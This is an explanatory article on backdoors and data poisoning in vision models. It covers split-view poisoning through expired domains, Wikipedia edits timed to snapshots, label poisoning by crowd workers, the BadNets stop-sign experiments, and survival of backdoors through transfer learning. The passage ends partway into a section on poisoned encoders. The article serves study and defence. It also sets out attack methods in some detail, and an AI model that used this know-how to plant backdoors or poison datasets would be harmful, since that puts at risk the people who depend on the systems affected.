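# Backdoors planted in vision models through outsourced and crowd-sourced training data

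## What a backdoored vision model is and where its training data come from

A backdoor in a vision model is hidden behaviour, learned in training, that makes the model err in a chosen way when a particular visual cue is present but lets it work normally otherwise. The cue, called the trigger, can be a sticker, a pair of glasses or a faint pattern over the whole image. The answer the attacker wants is called the target label. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, compared this with an older kind of backdoor, malicious code that gives extra privileges to anyone who types the attacker's password. In their example, the password is a pair of reading glasses, and a face recognition system identifies anyone wearing them as one particular person.

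An attacker can plant a backdoor without breaking into the finished system. They can alter some of the images or labels the model learns from, which is called data poisoning, or train the model on the builder's behalf.

### How a classifier learns and how its builder tests it

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs one probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

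Training starts from a collection of images, each with a label that names its class. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the label. The loss is near zero when the model gives the labelled class almost all the probability, and large when it gives that class almost none. The training program adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the total loss over all the examples. This procedure doesn't check whether a label is correct or why a certain kind of image carries it, so the model can learn any pattern that lowers the loss.

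A large model can reach a low loss on its training images by memorising them, so builders hold back some labelled images and measure accuracy on those. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how a customer who has hired someone else to train a model can use this as an acceptance test. The customer accepts the model only if its accuracy on the held-out images reaches a target, which might come from the customer's knowledge of the task, a simpler model trained in-house or a service agreement. This is a reasonable test for accidental failures, because a model that has learned badly will usually score badly. But it covers only the kinds of image in the held-out set, which is very unlikely to include a secret trigger.

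### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. It means little without the absolute number of such examples, because even 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images is 40,000 images. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

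Researchers calculate the attack success rate over different sets of images. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, use the whole test set. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) leaves out images that belong to the target class. This is better practice, because a model that labels a cat as a cat has not been fooled. Even a model with no backdoor can have an attack success rate of 6%, because models ordinarily confuse some classes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained models on entirely correct labels and tested them on triggered images. The models labelled only 0.1% of trucks as deer, but 6.1% of dogs as cats.

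Why training produces a backdoor is easiest to see from the quantity that it minimises. Let *D*<sub>clean</sub> be the untouched examples and *D*<sub>poison</sub> the attacker's, and let ℓ be the loss of the model *f* on an image *x* with label *y*. The total is

$$L = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \ell(f(x),y) \; + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{poison}}} \ell(f(x),y)$$

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) splits the objective this way, though with averages instead of sums, and describes the result as two tasks learned at once. The builder minimises the whole objective without knowing that it has two parts. The parts barely conflict because the clean images do not carry the trigger, so a model can learn to respond to the trigger while leaving its other answers almost unchanged.

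In a hypothetical example, a recycling firm wants a camera to sort waste into ten classes, including "cardboard" and "battery". Batteries must come off the belt because they can catch fire. The firm trains on 50,000 images, and an attacker controls 250 of them, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. These 250 images show assorted objects with a certain sticker, all labeled "cardboard".

Suppose the loss on an image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, a common choice. A model that ignores the sticker has an average loss of 0.100 on the 49,750 clean images, for a total of 4,975. On the attacker's images it gives "cardboard" a probability of only 1%, for a loss of about 4.6 each and a total of 1,151. Half a percent of the data therefore accounts for nearly a fifth of the overall loss of 6,126. A model that has learned the sticker gives "cardboard"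 a probability of 97% on those images, which cuts their total loss to about 8. Even if its average loss on clean images rises to 0.101, its overall loss is only about 5,033, so training strongly favours the backdoored model.

Now the acceptance test. The firm asks for 93% on 10,000 clean held-out images:

| | Model trained on clean data | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images answered correctly, of 10,000 | 9,420 (94.2%) | 9,400 (94.0%) |
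| Result of the acceptance test | pass | pass |
| Triggered images answered "cardboard", of the 9,000 that show something else | 90 (1%) | 8,730 (97%) |

The last row is the attack success rate, which the firm never computes because it does not know about the sticker. The problem is worse if the firm takes its held-out set from the same poisoned supply. About 50 of the 10,000 test images then carry the sticker and the false label, and the backdoored model's cardboard predictions on them count as correct. It would score about 94.0%, against 93.7% for the model trained on clean data.

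Real backdoors can reduce accuracy more than this. Dey and Islam reproduced an attack that changes only the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Changing 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels (3%) produced an attack success rate of 99.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 89.5%. Whether a customer would reject the model over a three-point drop depends on their accuracy target.

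### Four problems that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input altered at the time of use to fool a model that was trained honestly. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker using adversarial examples has to find an existing weakness, whereas someone who plants a backdoor chooses the cue in advance and can choose one that wouldn't look odd. Planting and using a backdoor requires more access, however. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists backdoors as the only attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

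Other poisoning attacks try to make a model useless by lowering its accuracy across the board. NIST notes that ordinary performance measurements usually expose this kind of poisoning, so the acceptance test works against it. Gu and colleagues likewise note that anyone who checked the model on held-out images would have noticed an earlier attack, in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a model misread one class 99% of the time.

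Poisoning aimed at one image, such as a single photograph of a person, is harder to catch. The model misclassifies that image and handles the rest normally, so held-out accuracy hardly changes. NIST calls this targeted poisoning. It involves no trigger, so the attacker does not need to influence the input later, but also cannot extend the effect to new images at will.

Models also learn shortcuts by accident. A model that relies on a background or an object that often appears beside its target can be accurate on familiar data and fail once that connection changes (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026). Some shortcuts are invisible, because the subject of a photograph often correlates with how it was taken or stored. In a large web collection, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (*Invisible Shortcuts*, 2026) found that pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of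 plots of land. They also recompressed the images of ImageNet, a standard labelled photo collection, so that each class tended to share one JPEG setting. The stronger they made this link, the more an image's compression affected the trained model's answers.

A backdoor can closely resemble a shortcut that a model learns from untampered data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models, although nobody had tampered with either dataset. They then deliberately created a backdoor from an equally natural cue by pasting hats onto training images of cats and leaving the labels correct. Afterwards, a hat on some other subject made the model more likely to answer "cat".

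Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. That seems right if we consider only the dataset. The hats differ from the tennis ball because someone put them there to control the model. A suspicious cue is a real weakness in either case, but a defender needs evidence about where the images came from before calling it an attack.

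### How data and models reach a builder

Few people who build vision models can photograph and label all the images they need. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how practitioners have had to automate and outsource data curation to meet demand, often with no trustworthy person overseeing the result.

Models that learn from captions need the most training data. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP turns each image and each caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be compared with others by distance. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the same batch. The caption serves as the label, so no annotator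 has to write one. The method is still in use on a larger scale. Mistral trained the model in *Clipstral* (2026) from a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs.

Public collections of this size often come as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for instance, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains that publishers of such lists do not distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy concerns and copyright. Each builder downloads the images later from whoever then controls the addresses, possibly someone who has bought an expired domain. Curation is mostly automatic. The makers of LAION-400M took image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discarded those whose image and caption had CLIP embeddings too far apart, according to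 *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025).

Other collections, such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia, regularly publish snapshots of their whole content, so everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same files. In guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned that Wikipedia takes its snapshots twice a month at known times. An edit made just before a snapshot can enter the copy before anyone reverts it.

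Labels can come from a different source than the pictures. Crowd workers labelled ImageNet, for example, while some firms use an in-house team. Chen and colleagues argue that one dishonest member of such a team could slip in the few dozen examples their attack needs. A builder may also let an existing model write the labels. In each case, the builder doesn't choose the labels itself, even if it collected every picture. With user uploads, the same stranger supplies both the picture and the label. Radford and colleagues mention vision systems trained on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photos; the users' hashtags served as labels in that work.

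Someone who buys a dataset can question the seller about it but still depends on the seller's sources. The joint guidance advises buyers to consider demanding formal certification that a dataset contains no known compromised data, though such a certificate covers only the problems the seller knows about.

Finally, a builder can obtain the trained model instead of the data. In outsourced training, the customer sends a hired trainer the network design and the training images, and gets back the trained parameters. Smaller projects more commonly download a pretrained model and adapt it by transfer learning, which means retraining some or all of it on new data. Mistral, for example, offers Clipstral's parameters for download. A builder who adapts such a model may own every image used in the retraining and still depend on billions of images that other people gathered for the original training.

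It is less clear how many builders are exposed in these ways. In a survey of AI practitioners reported in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 7.4% said that between half and three quarters of their training data was public, and another 10% reported a higher share. Only a minority of that sample therefore relied heavily and directly on public data. The same paper found that most poisoning studies let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, far more than an outsider could usually reach. Carlini and colleagues similarly complain that, in a very large literature, researchers assume the attacker can modify the training set and study only what happens next. In 2023 they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

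For deployed vision models to be at risk, then, all of the following must be true:

- An outsider can get altered images, false labels or a tampered model into what the builder uses.
- The amount the outsider controls is enough to plant a backdoor, and the backdoor survives any later retraining.
- Neither people nor automated checks catch it before or after the model goes into service.
- The attacker can present the trigger to the deployed system, and it still works through a real camera.
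- The model's error leads to actual harm, such as a door opening for the wrong person or a car failing to stop.

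## How outsiders can get images and labels into a training set

Many vision models are trained on data from public web pages. Anyone can look up who controls those pages, so researchers can measure part of an outsider's access to the data. In 2022 and 2023, Carlini and colleagues did this for popular image collections by buying web domains that the collections relied on and counting the downloads that reached them. They never served an altered picture. There is less evidence on access through people such as crowd workers, contractors and users who upload pictures.

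### Pictures that change after the curator has checked them

According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the non-profit compiled LAION-5B by downloading images to check them against their captions and then discarding them, so it can share only the image addresses and captions. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the images in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes, while a cleaned list of the dataset's English-language part, which LAION shares on Hugging Face, takes up 467 gigabytes.

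The builder trains on whatever pictures the listed web addresses serve months or years after the curator checked them. Carlini and colleagues call a deliberate change in between split-view poisoning. The attacker can't add addresses to the list or rewrite captions, but they can choose an address whose caption mentions apples, for example, and serve a picture of something else. The caption stays the same but no longer matches the picture, so the model learns from a false label.

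To do this, the attacker must control a listed address. The website's owner already does, and so would anyone who broke into the site. Carlini and colleagues set those cases aside and studied lapsed domains, which any outsider can register. Domain names are leased, so if the holder stops paying, someone else can take over the name and decide what every address under it serves. Attackers had already used lapsed domains, including those of defunct banks, to spread malware or steal data.

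Most broken links are not on expired domains that an outsider could buy. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of LAION-5B links were dead in its experiments, but Carlini and colleagues found that only 0.3% to 0.6% of the images in each of the dataset's three parts were on expired domains. The other dead links are presumably on sites that still have an owner.

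### How much of the data was for sale

In May 2022 and again in August, Carlini and colleagues used two locations to look up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, then checked which of those were for sale. They later added three datasets from 2023. The table below shows eight of the original ten. The purchasable shares are minimums, and the last column multiplies them by the size of each dataset.

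| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 | Purchasable images, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
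| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for no more than about $60 a year. That is roughly 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. Earlier poisoning experiments on captioned images had often needed no more than 0.01%.

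The last three rows are face datasets, in which each image address is labeled with one person's name, usually a celebrity's. Between 3.7% and 6.5% of their images were on expired domains, the highest shares in the survey. Those percentages overstate what an attacker could easily get, because $1,000 bought well under 1% of the images in any of the three, and only about 190 pictures in PubFig. The new owner of a domain also couldn't change the names, so they would have been limited to the people whose pictures that domain happened to host.

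Even a new dataset can be vulnerable, though the domains in older ones have had more time to expire. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it was released, while their survey was under way. They found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. The compilers had spent nearly a year gathering the addresses, and some of the earliest had lapsed by the time they finished.

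### Who would have received the altered pictures

Controlling an old address helps an attacker only if people are still downloading the picture from it. To find out whether they were, Carlini and colleagues registered six expired domains for each of the ten datasets and logged all requests for twelve months from August 2022. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from crawlers that weren't downloading the datasets.

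The researchers counted a download only when a single network address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled for that dataset, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of the address's requests to those domains also had to be for pictures in the dataset. For CC-3M, a set of captioned web photos, these conditions cut 2,401 network addresses to 64. The order of the requests is further evidence that these were real downloads. Each dataset's list is in random order, and most downloaders requested the pictures in that order, which a chance visitor would be unlikely to do.

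Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their paper attributes this total to six months of tracking, although it describes the logging as lasting a year. The rate ranged from at least two downloads a month for one part of LAION-5B to at least 29 for CC-3M. The method misses downloads that were spread over several network addresses or covered only part of a list. Partial downloads matter because people mostly use the billion-image lists as a source for smaller selections.

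The log shows that altered pictures would have reached hundreds of working copies of the data, but it can't show what any of these people trained or whether the result was ever deployed. Builders who reused a copy from before the purchase would not have received the altered pictures.

### What replacing a thousand pictures did

Earlier experiments had poisoned models trained on about 3 million captioned images, and the attacker could write the captions as well as supply the images. Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing only the images would work on LAION-400M, a dataset over a hundred times larger. They replaced some images in their own copy of the dataset and trained one CLIP-style model on it.

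"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested an attack on ten ordinary images, each assigned a wrong ImageNet class such as "apple". For each image, the paper selected 1,000 captions that mentioned the wrong class and whose original pictures were at web addresses an attacker could have bought, then replaced those pictures with the chosen image. The 1,000 replacements made up 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model gave the assigned wrong class for six of the ten images.

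A second test targeted the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP embeddings to block sexual content. The researchers placed ten harmless images at addresses whose captions the dataset had marked as unsafe, again using 1,000 addresses per image. The filter then flagged nine of the ten. Because training a CLIP model is expensive, the researchers tested all twenty attacks in a single training run, replacing about 20,000 images in total, or 0.005% of the dataset.

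These attacks were targeted poisoning rather than backdoors, because they used no trigger. Each changed the model's answer to one fixed image that it had seen a thousand times in training. The researchers also chose only classes with enough captions available, at least 1,000 on cheap domains. A builder who deleted duplicate images before training would have removed nearly all of the poison. The experiment does show, more narrowly, that an attacker who controls images but not captions can still change what a very large model learns.

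### Whether the lists now carry hashes

Split-view poisoning fails if the publisher stores a hash of each picture (a short code calculated from the file) and the downloader rejects any picture whose hash has changed. A reviewer of the paper objected that the attack therefore works only where this standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it had been missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Two of the face collections did have hashes, but most of the popular programs for downloading them ignored the hashes.

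After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. But three web datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

LAION-5B's successor, released in August 2024, is still a list of links, 5.5 billion in all. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes each entry as an address with a hash of the image file. LAION (2024) states that it calculated the hashes in March 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues, to keep false pictures out. LAION had discarded the original downloads, so the hashes presumably record what the addresses served in early 2023. If so, they would catch images swapped after that, but not before.

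Dataset builders can also skip the hash check. Carlini and colleagues added it as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But a strict check also discards images that a website has only resized, and they report that the makers of LAION-400M left the dataset's hashes optional for this reason.

Publishing addresses is still normal practice. LAION's *Open by default* lists a newer collection of 1.3 billion video addresses from Common Crawl. The cleaned English list on Hugging Face showed 1,781 monthly downloads in May 2026, though this counts downloads of the list, not of the pictures.

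### Edits timed to a snapshot

A dataset distributed as a finished copy doesn't have this gap, but it can have another. An edit made just before a scheduled snapshot stays in the copy even if editors soon reverse it. Carlini and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this "frontrunning poisoning". They studied it on Wikipedia, where vandalism usually lasts only minutes.

The attacker needs to know when the snapshot will reach a given article. Copying English Wikipedia takes most of a day and follows the same order each time, so the attacker can usually predict this to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues also studied 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of the reversals of bad edits came more than an hour after the edit.

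They combined the two findings into an estimate of how often a timed edit would get into the snapshot:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-r_i)(1-m_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of articles, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that editors reverse the edit to article *i* before the snapshot, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. Editing early to avoid missing the snapshot gives editors more time to reverse the change. With the best timing and cautious assumptions, *A* was 6.5%. Estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

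The 6.5% is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article survives in the snapshot. That is a reasonable chance for an attacker who cares about a few articles and can try again at the next snapshot. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, overstates the finding when it says that attackers can poison 6% to 7% of the text in a snapshot and that this measurably contaminates training data. Carlini and colleagues edited nothing, and they expected edit limits and bans to stop anyone who tried to alter articles on that scale.

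The measurements cover edits to Wikipedia articles, so they apply only indirectly to vision models. Carlini and colleagues noted that some lists of image addresses include many pictures from Wikipedia, but they did not estimate how long a swapped picture would stay up.

Attackers can also publish pictures on their own site and wait for a crawler. They control both the picture and the caption, but can't be sure anyone will collect them, and a filter like LAION's may discard a picture whose caption doesn't match it. A picture swapped in after the dataset's release doesn't go through that filter. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the American edition of the joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre helped write, treats raw web crawls as the riskiest kind of source because they have no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no original version to compare against. The agencies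 advise organisations that can't check such data to avoid it for now.

### People who supply pictures and labels

Many builders also rely on strangers to label their data. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of FLIC, an image dataset whose makers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to label the images. Other projects use volunteers. In either case, someone could tamper with the data before the curator receives it.

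An outsider's job determines what they can change. A contractor who takes the photographs can put a sticker in some of them, whereas a labeller can change only the labels. Changing labels can be enough to plant a backdoor. The label-only attack that Dey and Islam reproduced on CIFAR-10 changed 3% of the labels and none of the images.

There is good evidence that online workers often give poor answers. Hershkovitz cites a study by Ahler and colleagues in which 25% to 35% of responses on Mechanical Turk looked suspicious or unreliable, and insincere answers more than tripled between 2018 and 2020. Hershkovitz concludes that if 3% to 5% of annotators worked together, they could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The Ahler study does not directly support that conclusion, because it measured carelessness and insincerity, and careless workers are not trying to teach a model a particular wrong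 label. But it does suggest that a saboteur's wrong labels would be mixed in with many wrong labels from other workers.

Much also depends on how the buyer combines the answers. Suppose that a share *p* of the workers conspire, that each image goes to three workers at random, and that the majority decides. If honest workers are always right, the conspirators get their way only when they hold at least two of the three places, which happens with probability

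$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If 5% of the workers conspire, voting limits them to about 0.7% of the labels, compared with 5% if each image went to one person. If 3% conspire, they control less than 0.3%. Changing 3% of the labels, as in the CIFAR-10 attack, would take about one worker in ten, and the conspirators could not choose which images they were given. Honest mistakes help them a little, because a single conspirator can win a vote when a careless worker picks the same wrong label. Even so, voting means that the attack needs a sizeable group rather than a few people. A smaller group could still succeed if changing a fraction of a percent of the labels is enough to plant the backdoor.

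Voting doesn't protect against someone who can edit the labels after the votes are in. Hershkovitz lists employees, contractors and intruders as people who could do this, and expects AI agents that collect and curate a company's data to become another route, because an attacker who took over such an agent could alter the data through it. People with this access can choose the exact images instead of depending on which tasks they are assigned, and they could quickly alter the few dozen examples that Chen and colleagues had in mind. The NSA and its partners advise that whoever revises a dataset should sign the change digitally, which would at least attach a name to it.

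User uploads give an attacker the easiest access to a training set. In 2018 the makers of Adblock Plus were developing Sentinel, a neural network that finds advertisements in screenshots of Facebook, and they asked users to contribute screenshots from their own feeds. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that anyone could contribute, including people who earn money from advertisements. Such a person could submit images containing a backdoor and later use the trigger to get advertisements past the blocker, and the developers had no way to tell malicious contributors from honest ones.

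Volunteers also write the rule lists for ordinary ad blockers, but each rule is a readable line of text that a maintainer can inspect before accepting it. A maintainer cannot tell from looking at a few thousand screenshots what a network will learn from them. Tramèr and colleagues described the attack without carrying it out, so the case demonstrates an opportunity and a motive, but not a working backdoor.

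### The search for real attacks

Someone may already have carried out such a cheap attack. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains whose pictures and owner had both changed since the dataset's release. Changed pictures alone are weak evidence of an attack because they are so common. In LAION-400M, they counted 175 million altered images by April 2022, five months after the release, and about three quarters of the domains hosted at least one.

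"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" looked for past attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and whose images had also changed. For CC-3M, the original images were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, only one met both conditions, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter image comparison flagged two more, but neither had actually changed owners. For LAION-400M, only the embeddings of the original images were available. A check of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, found nothing malicious.

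This is evidence against widespread abuse of expired domains up to August 2022, but it covers only two datasets and none of the face collections. The search would have missed pictures that owners altered on their own sites, pictures that carried a trigger from the day they went online, and changes too small to noticeably change an image's embedding.

Later accounts have not added a real case involving images. The NSA and its partners call split-view and frontrunning poisoning viable threats even from attackers with few resources, but they base this on the 2023 research and describe no attack on web data. Hershkovitz's memorandum of April 2026 lists four prominent "real-world" cases. Two are research studies, one by Carlini and colleagues, who poisoned no public dataset, and one on doses of the drug warfarin. The other two are real events, but they concern text. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot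 Tay to misbehave in 2016, and a Russian-linked network spreads propaganda where language models may pick it up.

The closest thing to a real incident involving images is a protest. After the release of Stable Diffusion, artists on the portfolio site ArtStation uploaded pictures bearing the words "NoAI" to taint future training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) takes this as a sign that targeted poisoning of image generators is "no longer just academic conjecture". These outsiders had no trouble getting their pictures online, but they wanted everyone to see the slogan, and it was not tied to a hidden trigger or target label.

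The lack of recorded attacks is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. LAION's experience suggests that unwanted pictures can go unnoticed for a long time. LAION filtered LAION-5B for child abuse images before releasing it in 2022, yet in December 2023 a researcher at Stanford reported about 1,000 links to suspected material. LAION then found 2,236 such links, many of them probably dead, by comparing its hashes with lists of known images from child-protection organisations. The same method would not work for poisoned pictures, because nobody keeps a list of known ones. An attacker would also have good reason to keep a backdoor secret, and the model would still work normally for everyone else.

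Another, less worrying explanation is that attackers often have easier options. Tramèr and colleagues fooled seven visual ad detectors, including two networks modelled on Sentinel, in 95% to 100% of cases by making barely visible changes to advertisements or web pages. An advertiser could do this after downloading and studying the ad blocker, without touching its training data. Poisoning is more useful against a model that the attacker can't inspect, such as one that a company keeps on its own servers.

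## What changes when the training itself is outsourced

Outsiders who supply only images or labels depend on the builder's training program to turn that data into a backdoor. A hired trainer runs the program and can change it. Gu and colleagues studied this more powerful attacker in 2017 and used "BadNets" to mean the networks such an attacker would return.

### What a trainer can do that a data supplier can't

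In the BadNets scenario, the customer chooses the network's design, and the trainer has to keep to it. This rules out the simplest backdoor, a second network that watches for the trigger and overrides the first. The trainer must instead fit the backdoor into the parameters of the network the customer ordered. Otherwise they are free to add poisoned images, change how the training runs or write parameters in by hand, as long as the result meets two conditions:

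$$\text{acc}(f_{\text{adv}}, D_{\text{held-out}}) \ge a^{*} \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{\text{adv}}(x) \ne f_{\text{honest}}(x) \ \text{ for triggered } x$$

Here *f*<sub>adv</sub> is the model the customer receives, *f*<sub>honest</sub> is the one an honest trainer would have produced, and *a*\* is the target accuracy in the customer's acceptance test. The trainer never sees the held-out images.

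| | Someone who can only add data | Someone who trains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Can change | Some of the images, labels or captions | The training data, loss function, training schedule and parameters |
| Can't change | The rest of the data or the way the builder trains | The network design or the customer's held-out images |
| What the customer can check | The poisoned data, the training run and the finished model | The finished model, and the customer's own data, which may be perfectly clean |
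| How the customer can start again | Remove suspicious examples and retrain | Pay someone else to train the model |

A customer who searches its own images for poison will therefore find nothing if the trainer added the poison later. Abbasi and colleagues note that attackers who edit a model's parameters directly may also leave no trace in any dataset. The customer can still test the model, but cryptographers have proved that a trainer can plant some backdoors that no practical amount of testing will find.

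### The digit experiment

Gu and colleagues used few of a trainer's extra powers in their first experiments. They mostly poisoned the training data, as an outsider might, and then trained the network in the usual way.

The researchers began with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a network that normally reads 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was one or more bright pixels in a corner that is dark in ordinary images. In the simplest attack, they trained the network to read one digit as another whenever the trigger was present, and they tried all 90 possible pairs. The error rate on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger.

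In a harder version, the network had to classify every triggered digit as the next digit up, so it needed to recognise both the digit and the trigger. It succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor, so an acceptance test would not have distinguished them.

The attack worked when 10% of the training set, roughly 6,000 images, carried the trigger. Few outsiders could supply that much of a builder's data, but a trainer can add as many images as they like because nobody else sees the final set. For some attacks, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the backdoor. Someone who only supplies data could not have done this.

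### Stop signs with stickers

The second experiment used a detector that finds and classifies road signs in images from a car-mounted camera. The dataset had 8,612 images of American signs in three classes. The researchers digitally added a picture about the size of a Post-it note to some of the stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. They trained three backdoored detectors, each with a different picture as its trigger. All figures in the table are percentages.

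| Detector | Average accuracy | Stop signs | Speed-limit signs | Warning signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 93.7 |

All three backdoored detectors classified over 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average clean accuracy stayed within three points of the honest detector's. Gu and colleagues conclude that the backdoored detectors would pass validation, but that depends on what the customer measures. Average accuracy doesn't reflect the loss on ordinary speed-limit signs, which reached 12 points for the detector with the bomb trigger. A customer who required 85% accuracy in every class would have accepted the honest detector and rejected all three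 backdoored ones. But the customer would have had to choose that threshold without an honest detector for comparison, and a trainer who expected such a test could have kept training until the model passed.

To test the attack outside the dataset, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The 95% is the detector's confidence in its answer to one photograph, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on the road.

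### From American signs to Swedish ones

Gu and colleagues then asked whether a backdoor would survive if someone downloaded the American detector and adapted it to Swedish signs. Their hypothetical user kept the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features such as edges and shapes. The user replaced the layers that turn those features into an answer and trained the new ones from scratch on clean Swedish images.

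| Swedish detector built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored detector, strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor only partly survived. The trigger lowered the second detector's accuracy by 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for the clean one, but the detector still classified most triggered signs correctly. The attacker could also no longer control which wrong answer it gave.

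The explanation lies in the layers that the user kept. In a backdoored American detector, the researchers had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only when the trigger was present. The same neurons responded to triggered signs in the Swedish detector. Each unit in the first new layer adds up the outputs *a<sub>i</sub>* of the old neurons, each multiplied by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*. Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss ℓ changes with it:

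$$z=\sum_i w_i a_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,a_i$$

A neuron that responds only to the trigger has an output close to zero on every clean Swedish image. The right-hand expression is therefore close to zero too, so training barely changes that neuron's weight from its random starting value. When a trigger appears, the neuron adds a large and more or less random amount to *z*, which can make the answer wrong but can't reliably produce a chosen one.

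For the last row of the table, the researchers edited the American detector's parameters to make these neurons respond more strongly, which someone who can only supply data could not do. The edit lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 4.4 points below the honest detector's. At the strongest setting they tried, accuracy was 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean ones, and a customer might well have rejected the model.

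### Poisoned encoders

Many builders now start from an encoder, a network that turns an image into an embedding, and choose the classes themselves. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed how an attacker who tampers with an encoder can choose which wrong answer a customer's classifier will later give.

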